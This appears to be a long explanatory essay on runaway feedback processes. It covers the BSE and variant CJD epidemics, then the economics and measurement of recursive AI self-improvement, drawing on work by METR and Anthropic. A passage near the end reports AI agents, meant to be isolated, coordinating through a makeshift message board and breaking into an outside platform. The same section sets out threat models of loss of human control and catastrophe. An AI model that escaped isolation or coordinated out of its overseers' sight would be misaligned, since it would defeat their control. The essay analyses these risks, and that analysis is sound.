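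BSE therefore had two reproduction numbers, one for prions inside a cow and one for infections between cows. The biology of the protein kept prions multiplying inside the cow, while the spread between cows depended almost entirely on what people put in the feed. In 1999 Neil Ferguson, Roy Anderson and colleagues estimated that the most infectious cattle might have infected up to 400 others each.

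John Wilesmith, the laboratory's epidemiologist, traced the disease to meat-and-bone meal by comparing what affected herds had eaten. The government banned ruminant protein in feed for cattle and sheep from 18 July 1988. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that the ban soon pushed the reproduction number below one.

The ban did not look like a success at first, because animals infected before it kept falling ill for years. Cases peaked in 1992. According to *The emergence of bovine spongiform encephalopathy and related diseases* (1998), Britain had reported more than 170,000 cases by the end of 1997, with at least one in about two thirds of its dairy herds. The total eventually reached about 185,000.

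More than 40,000 of these cattle were born after the ban. Some farmers used up old feed, and mills kept putting meat-and-bone meal in feed for pigs and poultry, which contaminated cattle feed made with the same equipment. Officials had assumed traces would not matter. Later experiments showed that a thousandth of a gram of brain from a sick cow could infect a calf.

### "Most unlikely"

The government asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a four-member working party on the risks. None of the members specialised in spongiform encephalopathies. At its first meeting, in June 1988, the working party advised destroying cattle with symptoms, a step officials had proposed in February. Ministers agreed, and the policy began in August.

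The working party reported in February 1989. It expected cattle to be a "dead-end host" and thought it "most unlikely" that BSE would have any implications for human health, but warned that if this judgement was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". It forecast 17,000 to 20,000 cattle cases in all, about a tenth of the eventual total.

The working party relied on evidence from scrapie. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for centuries, and CJD was no more common in countries with scrapie than in countries without it. If BSE was scrapie in a new host, it too was probably harmless to people. The working party saw less need for caution with cattle that were infected but still looked healthy. It wanted manufacturers to keep certain organs out of baby food but did not ask for the same protection for everyone else.

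According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, ministers said on the day the report was published that the risk to people appeared "remote" and gave the "most unlikely" judgement. In June the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, told Parliament that the government had acted on every recommendation, and he described going further as "a matter of extreme prudence" (Hansard, 1989). From November 1989, this important further step made it illegal in England and Wales to sell the brain, spinal cord and several other organs of cattle for people to eat.

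In May 1990 a Siamese cat in Bristol died of a spongiform encephalopathy, a disease vets had not seen in cats before. BSE appeared to have crossed a species barrier that scrapie had not. That month MacGregor's successor, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras, and the chief medical officer said that British beef was safe to eat.

Enforcement was loose. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord on carcasses that abattoirs had passed as fit for food. By then the CJD surveillance unit in Edinburgh was receiving reports of patients who were unusually young for the disease.

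On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the House of Commons that ten people had developed a new form of CJD. He said the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban on offal. The European Union banned exports of British beef within a week. Britain removed nearly all cattle older than thirty months from the food supply and, over the following years, slaughtered and destroyed more than four million animals, most of which had no sign of disease. Laboratory studies soon showed that the agent of the new form, called variant CJD, behaved like the agent of BSE rather than that of ordinary CJD.

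### What caused the delay

The dates do not support the claim that people died because experts dismissed the prion theory. The feed ban came twenty months after pathologists identified BSE, and it was based on Wilesmith's survey of herds, which would have implicated the feed whether the agent was a virus or a protein. Scientists had known since the 1940s that scrapie could survive formaldehyde, and experiments had shown which organs carried the most infection, so even a government that believed in slow viruses had good reason to keep cattle brains out of food.

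Accepting the prion theory would also not have answered the main question in 1989, which was whether the cattle agent could infect people. The theory allowed for barriers between species, since a prion converts a protein most easily when the two have similar sequences, but nobody could yet calculate how strong the barrier between cattle and people was. Earlier acceptance might have led to earlier tests for abnormal PrP, which could have found infected cattle that looked healthy, but it is hard to show that this would have changed the decisions of 1988 and 1989.

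The analogy with scrapie did more harm. It was a natural-experiment argument, based on the fact that people had eaten mutton for centuries without disaster. Southwood's group had to ask whether sheep scrapie could stand in for BSE, just as physicists had to ask whether collisions between iron nuclei could stand in for collisions between gold nuclei. The evidence that it could was thin. Researchers already knew that passing scrapie from one species to another could change which animals it infected next. Even if BSE had begun as scrapie, centuries of eating mutton safely would have been little evidence that beef was safe.

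The analogy with scrapie was a defensible first guess in early 1989, and the working party said how serious an error would be. The guess needed revising after the cat died in 1990, because the new disease had infected a species that scrapie was not known to infect. Officials kept reassuring the public for almost six more years.

Southwood himself later blamed the agriculture ministry, which was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety. In *'Too secret...too late'*, he accuses it of too much secrecy, starting too late and an "over-optimistic interpretation of scientific advice". He was defending his own report, which is a reason to discount his account somewhat, but the ministers' statements support him on the last point. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone go further in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*. Many of the policy-makers responsible later called their approach ultra-precautionary,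 but the pair argue that it was neither truly precautionary nor faithful to the available evidence.

The official inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000 after almost three years of work. It concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk to people was remote, and they were so preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction that they campaigned to reassure the public, which the inquiry called a mistake. It judged most of the precautions sensible but found that they were not always introduced promptly or enforced properly, partly because the people responsible did not think lives depended on them.

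Phillips also criticised the Southwood report for not explaining the basis of its judgement and for failing to recommend reasonable precautions against infected cattle without symptoms. Officials and ministers then treated the report as settled science for years, although it had been written quickly and with little evidence. The inquiry also doubted the analogy's premise that BSE came from scrapie. It thought BSE had probably begun in the 1970s with a new mutation in a cow or another animal.

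The scrapie analogy best explains why the first estimate of the risk was too low, and poor communication explains why the estimate stayed low and why abattoirs were careless. It is uncertain how many deaths the poor communication caused. Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, estimated that human exposure peaked in 1989, the year the offal ban began. Much of the damage had therefore happened before the worst reassurances, and Southwood doubted that anyone could ever attribute a particular death to lax enforcement after 1989.

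### Forecasts of a human epidemic

Variant CJD has killed far fewer people than many feared in 1996. Deaths in Britain peaked at 28 in 2000, according to *Prion Diseases*, and the last known British patient died in 2016. Roberts and colleagues count 178 cases in the UK and 232 worldwide.

Early forecasts varied widely. In 1997 Simon Cousens and colleagues calculated that the British total could be anywhere from 75 to 80,000, and in 2000 Azra Ghani, Ferguson and colleagues put the upper limit at 136,000. By 2004 there were enough cases for *Epidemiological evidence of higher susceptibility to vCJD in the young* to predict a total of about 172, close to the outcome. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) then allowed for people with other genetic types and for infection through blood, which widened the range again.

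| Year of forecast | Forecast for the UK | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 75 to 80,000 cases in total | 178 so far |
| 2000 | up to 136,000 deaths in total | 178 cases so far |
| 2004 | about 172 cases in total | 178 so far |
| 2010 | 84 to 3,000 further cases, median 390 | a handful |
| 2025 | 2.7 further cases on average, 48 per cent chance of none | not yet known |

The early forecasters did not know the incubation period. The few cases in 1996 fitted either a small epidemic with a short incubation period, of which they were already a large part, or the start of a huge one in which most victims would fall ill decades later. Kuru had shown that incubation could last for decades, so nobody could rule out the huge epidemic. As years passed without a steep rise in cases, the highest forecasts no longer fitted the data. Roberts and colleagues now estimate an average incubation period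 of about 12 years for the people who made up nearly all the cases.

The 1997 and 2000 ranges included the true total, so the calculations did not fail. But it would have been a serious mistake to plan for the top of the range as though it were the most likely result, or to treat the low end as a reason to relax. The 2010 forecast did worse, since even its lower limit was well above the few cases that followed.

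Genes account for some of the remaining uncertainty. From each parent, people inherit one of two amino acids, methionine or valine, at one position in PrP. About 40 per cent of people of European ancestry have methionine from both. Among patients with a definite diagnosis who had a genetic test, all but the man who died in 2016 belonged to this group. People with other combinations might simply take longer to fall ill.

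Roberts and colleagues examined a pessimistic scenario in which people of the other types are nearly as susceptible and take about 45 years on average to develop symptoms. This would produce 65 more cases, peaking in the early 2030s. It also implies five or six cases between 2024 and 2026, but surveillance had found none by September 2025. Doctors could be missing some, since they now examine the brains of fewer than a tenth of people who die with suspected CJD, down from 70 to 80 per cent two decades ago.

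#### Silent infections

Abnormal PrP collects in the appendix before symptoms begin, so researchers tried to count silent infections by testing appendices removed for other reasons. *Prevalence in Britain of abnormal prion protein in human appendices* (Gill, Spencer and colleagues, 2020) reports the third such survey and compares it with the first two.

| Survey | People tested | Positive samples | Rate per million |
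|---|---|---|---|
| First, operations in 1995–1999 | 12,674 | 3 | 237 |
| Second, operations in 2000–2012 | 32,441 | 16 | 493 |
| Third, operations before 1980 | 14,692 | 2 | 136 |
| Third, people born in 1996 or later | 14,824 | 5 | 337 |

The second survey's rate of about one in 2,000 would mean 30,000 carriers in a population of 60 million, or about 170 for every recognised case of variant CJD. This estimate caused much of the fear that blood and surgical instruments could spread a second epidemic.

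The third survey was a control. It covered people who had their appendix removed before BSE began, and people born after Britain had tightened its food rules. If the earlier positives came from infected beef, these groups should have had almost none. They had seven positives, and the difference from the second survey was not statistically significant.

One explanation is that people ate infected beef over a longer period than anyone had thought. All seven positives came from the edges of the supposedly safe periods, either from operations in 1977–1979 or from people born in 1996–2000, but that pattern could easily be chance. The other explanation is that a small share of healthy people have some abnormal PrP in the appendix for reasons unrelated to BSE. If so, the surveys are a poor measure of how many people were infected by eating beef.

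Infection from person to person has been rare. Three people developed variant CJD after blood transfusions, all given before Britain began removing white cells from donated blood in 1999. Garske and Ghani's model produced no self-sustaining epidemic even without further precautions, so the reproduction number between people was below one. The prions could still multiply inside each patient, but no route spread them between people as readily as contaminated feed had spread them between cattle.

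Some precautions against that second epidemic had drawbacks. Britain introduced disposable instruments for tonsil operations in 2001 and withdrew them in England within the year, after reports of more bleeding. Roberts and colleagues suggest reconsidering such measures but keeping the removal of white cells from blood, which has other benefits. They also want laboratories to keep examining unusual cases, because a study published in 2025 found that brain tissue from the 2016 patient produced a previously unknown prion strain in mice.

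## Recursive self-improvement: the argument and its critical condition

AI companies already use their systems to help build the next ones, so recursive self-improvement is easy to observe, unlike the mechanism behind prion diseases. The dispute is about whether this loop is, or could become, strong enough to run away.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, made the original argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". That conclusion doesn't follow, because although each machine would be a better designer than the last, its predecessors would already have made the easier improvements and left it the harder ones.

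Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a toy model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, so each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of research and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and speeds become infinite after four years. The model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, so it leaves out the growing difficulty of making computers faster.

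Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. In 2008 he debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might improve its own AI so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small innovations, which spread between competitors. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart set out in the 1960s to use computer tools to build better computer tools, but he had not taken over the world. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's process of self-improvement was too weak, because the tools left their users' brains unchanged.

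Hanson thought that machine intelligence might cut the doubling time of the world economy from about 15 years to between a week and a month, but he expected the growth to be spread across the economy. Neither man could measure how strong the feedback loop was.

### Four meanings of one term

People use "recursive self-improvement" for at least four different things. These definitions mostly follow Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*:

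- AI-assisted research, in which AI systems speed up some of the work of human researchers.
- Full automation, in which AI systems can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. (Companies might still employ people.)
- Self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or training compute.
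- Growth without limit in finite time, in which capability would pass every finite level before some fixed date.

Fully automating AI research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One automated researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down even though no human is involved. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers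 as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

Acceleration does not require full automation either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model in which people always keep some research tasks, but progress can still accelerate if the share they keep shrinks fast enough.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" causes similar confusion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for growth without limit in finite time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that AI compresses years of progress into months or less, a much weaker claim.

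### Why the loops must add up to more than one

Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, rises when researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. The training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, so by that measure *A* rose 700-fold.

Progress accelerates if the yearly percentage increase in *A* keeps rising. For that to happen, each time *A* grows by 1 per cent, the amount added each year must grow by more than 1 per cent. If it grows by exactly 1 per cent, the percentage increase stays the same.

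An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. With the number of people and the amount of compute fixed, a rise in *A* affects later improvements through two loops:

- It changes how hard the next improvement is to find. Let *d* be the elasticity of yearly improvement to *A* through this direct loop. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below one.
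- It makes AI models more capable, and more capable models contribute more to research. Let *c* be the elasticity of capability to *A*, and *s* the elasticity of yearly improvement to capability. A 1 per cent rise in *A* then adds *c* per cent to capability, which adds *c* × *s* per cent to yearly improvement.

Elasticities multiply along a loop because each step scales the result of the step before. The loops add together because they act on the same yearly improvement, and small percentage changes add up. The critical condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore

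*d* + *c* × *s* > 1

The table uses an invented value of 0.4 for *d*.

| *c* × *s* | Total | Growth rate after *A* has risen a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | half the original rate |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | unchanged |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | twice the original rate |

If the total is below one, AI progress would continue at a falling percentage rate, whereas a process with a reproduction number below one dies out. If the total stayed at 0.5, efficiency would eventually grow in proportion to the square of time.

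The elasticities can also change as AI improves, so a total above one today might not stay above one. The condition also leaves out the revenue that better AI earns, which pays for more chips and data that improve AI further. In Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model, such loops make acceleration easier to reach, but the researchers expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

### Putting numbers in

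To estimate the loop's strength, Cunningham and colleagues combine the work of people, experiments and AI systems into one quantity, research effort. Let *b* be the elasticity of yearly improvement to research effort, and *u* the elasticity of research effort to capability, so that *s* = *b* × *u*. If *d* is below one, the condition becomes

[*b* / (1 − *d*)] × *u* × *c* > 1

The part in square brackets is the return to research. When efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, the extra effort is just enough to offset the growing difficulty, and the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Efficiency, research staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at one.

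Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group, builds the index from many benchmarks by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models that took different tests. Tripling a model's training compute typically adds about seven points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same, and they define capability as the exponential of the index, which makes *c* about 6.5. The size of a point does not affect the verdict, because halving it would double *c* and halve *u*.

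The condition is now 1 × *u* × 6.5 > 1, so *u* must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence about *u*. As a rough substitute, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. They assume that AI gave no boost in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the company's newest model. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56, below the threshold of one. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold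 gain over the same 16 points.

Several of these inputs are guesses. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the survey was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. A programmer who works four times as fast does not quadruple research effort, because experiments still need compute. Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, with continuously compounded percentages.

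| Changed input | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Staff became twice as productive | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies to a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| The rise from twofold to fourfold came in the last four points | 15% | 17% | 1.1 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 42% | 9% | 0.21 |
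| Efficiency doubles every 4.5 months | 9% | 9% | 0.95 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |

Most of the alternatives come from published estimates. A doubling time of 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use, puts the loop almost exactly at its threshold. The row about the last four points is invented, but it shows how the method's average since early 2025 can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point has been increasing.

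Other corrections would lower the estimate of the loop's strength. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is below one unless efficiency is also growing faster. The calculation is reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but it provides little evidence about the newest models.

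### After full automation

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether acceleration has already begun, while Eth and Davidson ask whether it would begin once AI could do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Doubling the software's efficiency would then double the number of automated researchers, so *u* × *c* would equal one and acceleration would depend only on the return to research. Progress would accelerate if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubled the software's efficiency or produced an equivalent gain in capability.

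Some of their evidence came from image recognition, where the median estimate of the return was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. They widened this to between 1 and 4 to allow for new capabilities and for improvements after training. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute. Both adjustments are judgement calls large enough to change the conclusion.

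Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made later estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central values for three fields of AI research ran from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90 per cent ranges extended below one. If the average held and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

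Tadepalli considers how fast AI is taking over research and splits the return into efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of compute produces on tasks AI can do, and capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do. Running more copies of a system cannot make up for tasks it is unable to do, but a system that can do more tasks has to spread the same compute more thinly. Both returns must therefore exceed one for research to accelerate. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and 49 per cent of the simulations led to acceleration. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so this percentage is not the probability of a real explosion.

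A small error in any of these estimates could reverse the conclusion, as it could with a reproduction number near one. Formal models can also make guesses look like data. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 forecast by Davidson and Tom Houlden, complained that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five lab employees to guess.

Progress could be fast even with a return below one. Suppose AI software doubles in the first month after full automation and the return is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

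### Infinite growth and merely enormous growth

In the simplest models, any self-sustaining acceleration leads to infinite capability in finite time. Ord shows that this happens because the models treat feedback as instantaneous. In reality, somebody has to build and train a new system before it can help with the next one. If each cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period, and capability stays finite however large the improvements are.

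This offers little comfort in Solomonoff's model. If no doubling can take less than a month, computer speeds after four years would be about 64 times the original instead of infinite. But they would then double every month, increasing 4,096-fold in the following year. Ord also notes that a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would produce a decade of progress each year.

He thinks the most plausible path is for growth to accelerate while automation shortens the loop, continue as a fast exponential once the loop cannot get any shorter, and level off as AI approaches some ceiling. Hardware, training data or neural network design could impose a ceiling well below the limits of intelligence itself. Nobody knows how far above human ability the lowest ceiling is.

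### Diminishing returns and the meaning of intelligence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on insufficiently supported growth assumptions. He disputes the strong claim that self-improving systems would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. According to *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, he observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go and protein folding. The number of transistors on a chip rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent.

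The chess example depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, as Ord points out, so a steady gain in points each year means exponential growth in a player's odds of winning. This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it equally weakens any argument for an explosion that relies on a curve being steep on a particular scale. The critical condition avoids much of the problem because it concerns whether research speeds up, which doesn't require a natural unit of intelligence.

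The condition already accounts for diminishing returns through *d*, so their existence does not refute it. Thorstad's point about the burden of proof is stronger, because estimates of the return to research fall both above and below one. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that small differences in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can lead to large differences in what people design. But that comparison covers only the human range, so it cannot show that returns stay high beyond that range.

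In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet made a different objection, arguing that intelligence depends on tools, culture and surroundings, so a mind cannot set off an intelligence explosion by rewriting itself in isolation. He added that science already improves its own tools, yet advances at a roughly steady pace while its resources grow exponentially. But automated researchers would not be isolated, since they could read the literature, share results and run experiments. His point about science is another claim about the return to research, which may be different in AI than in science as a whole.

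In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, as opposed to skill at particular tasks. A company might raise its score on the Epoch index by training its models on more kinds of task without making them any better at learning. If research depends on learning unfamiliar things from little data, *u* could fall once AI has taken over the routine work.

### Compute for experiments

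Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas with experiments, which require compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study how the mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

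The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above one, plentiful researchers can compensate for scarce compute, but if it is below one, a fixed stock of compute eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu's first model, which counts raw compute, gave an elasticity of 2.58. Their second model, which counts experiments close to the size of the largest AI models, gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

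The data are not enough to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption alone keeps the number of large experiments constant, which makes the pessimistic result especially unreliable.

Eth and Davidson reply that researchers can often learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much training compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to run an experiment at a given level of capability. But this would not help if useful experiments had to match the most advanced models, because those models would benefit from the same algorithms.

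A related worry is that many past algorithmic improvements work well only at large scale, so progress might stall if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found these improvements because they expected more compute, and would look for different ones if they had to work with the compute they had.

Training takes time as well as compute, and the largest runs can last three months or more. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs, but each run would then produce a smaller gain in capability.

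### Narrow gains

AI has improved especially quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and use the result for training. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that such gains need not extend to the other abilities research requires. He cites a study in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished papers by human researchers. The agents could handle the engineering, but they did not abandon approaches that were clearly failing.

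Narrow ability might still speed up part of AI research, because a computer can often check whether a new algorithm runs faster. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could produce a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency while abilities that matter to the wider economy improve slowly.

Self-improvement could also produce a short spurt of progress. Suppose that training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step needed no compute at all, the total would only halve. Similarly, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no amount of research can more than double its speed. So AI could make a series of dramatic improvements and then run out of the kind it is good at.

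### From faster progress to catastrophe

A dangerous strangelet would destroy the Earth simply by growing. An AI system that gets better at AI research harms nobody by that alone, so the argument for a catastrophe needs further premises:

- The speed-up lasts long enough to produce systems far more capable than people.
- The gains extend to abilities that matter outside AI research, such as hacking, biology or persuasion.
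- Systems with those abilities do severe harm, either because they pursue aims that nobody intended or because people misuse them.
- Safeguards and institutions fail to prevent or contain the harm.

Speed makes the last premise more plausible. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that can design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each person, so designing both faster would favour the virus. They also warn that one company or state could gain such a large lead that ordinary checks on its power would stop working.

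Automated research could weaken human control directly. People who no longer do the research may lose the expertise to spot problems, and a system with unintended aims could pass them on to its successors. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation used a makeshift message board to coordinate, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Self-improvement did not cause the incident, but the incident shows that a developer can lose control of many agents at once.

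Other considerations weaken the argument. Laboratory experiments, factories and supply chains would still take time, and AI could speed up safety research too. People would also have some warning if AI far surpassed them in mathematics or hacking before it did in other fields.

A catastrophe does not require self-sustaining acceleration either, because dangerous systems could arrive at the present pace. Acceleration would mainly leave less time to respond. For now, people decide whether to start each large training run and how much computing power to give automated researchers, so they could interrupt the loop. But a company that stopped would risk falling behind its rivals, and it might have to decide whether to stop before anyone could tell if the loop had passed its threshold.

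## Recursive self-improvement: what measurements show

The most reliable way to find out whether AI speeds up work is to allow it on some tasks, chosen at random, and forbid it on the rest. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, did this with experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025. AI tools slowed them down by 20 per cent (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, according to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR.

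METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools, but decided the following February that the data were unreliable. More programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so results from the remaining volunteers would understate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

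The best-designed evidence is therefore also the most out of date. To see what it and the later evidence can show, it helps to restate the four claims in a fear of this kind for self-improvement:

1. A feedback loop strong enough to run away can exist.
2. Companies can build one.
3. Its gains carry over from tidy laboratory tasks to the wider world.
4. Nothing stops it in time.

METR's trial was evidence that companies had not built a self-improvement loop by early 2025, since tools that slow programmers down are unlikely to speed up AI research. It provides little evidence about whether they could build one later.

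### Anthropic's figures about itself

In June 2026 Anthropic published data on its own staff in *When AI builds itself*. By May, its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024.

Kwa uses a simple economic model to estimate how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code, and finds that it rises by less than eightfold. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time programming, and research output depends equally on programming and on everything else. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by the square root of eight, or 2.8, even if AI helps with nothing else. The estimate hardly changes if the two kinds of work are poor substitutes. Researchers would then shift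 time from programming to other research, so AI must have sped up programming by much more than eightfold to produce that much code.

The line count is the weak point, because AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's trial, ten programmers who worked both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task with it. Correcting for a middle value of 1.83 would lower Kwa's estimate to about two. People also ask AI for code they would not have bothered to write themselves, and some may program more because it has become more fun. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5-fold from coding agents, and adds that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

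Self-reports are even weaker evidence. The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used was the median answer when Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff, in March 2026, how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's programmers misjudged even the direction of the effect, although they had less experience with AI tools than Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) had found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

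Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

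Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so those percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement between models is more informative, but each percentage comes from 129 moments and has a margin of error of eight or nine points, and the judge was a Claude model.

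Tests with fixed goals give clearer results. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another test, AI agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers took a week to close 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while the agents closed 97 per cent of it in 800 cumulative hours.

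These tests are good evidence that companies can build systems that do substantial parts of AI research. The evidence that the gains carry over beyond the tests is weak, because people chose the supervision problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Inside Anthropic, the volume of new code has made human code review a bottleneck, which suggests that the need for human review may slow self-improvement, at least until AI can review the code too.

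### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these figures describe parts of the research process. METR tried to measure the result: how fast the models are improving. At Anthropic's invitation, METR researchers studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The researchers examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

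METR was fairly independent. It took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models for data analysis. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A reputation for fast progress might please investors, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was then calling on the industry to slow down.

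METR's central conclusion, published on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table collects the estimates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz, 2026).

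| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
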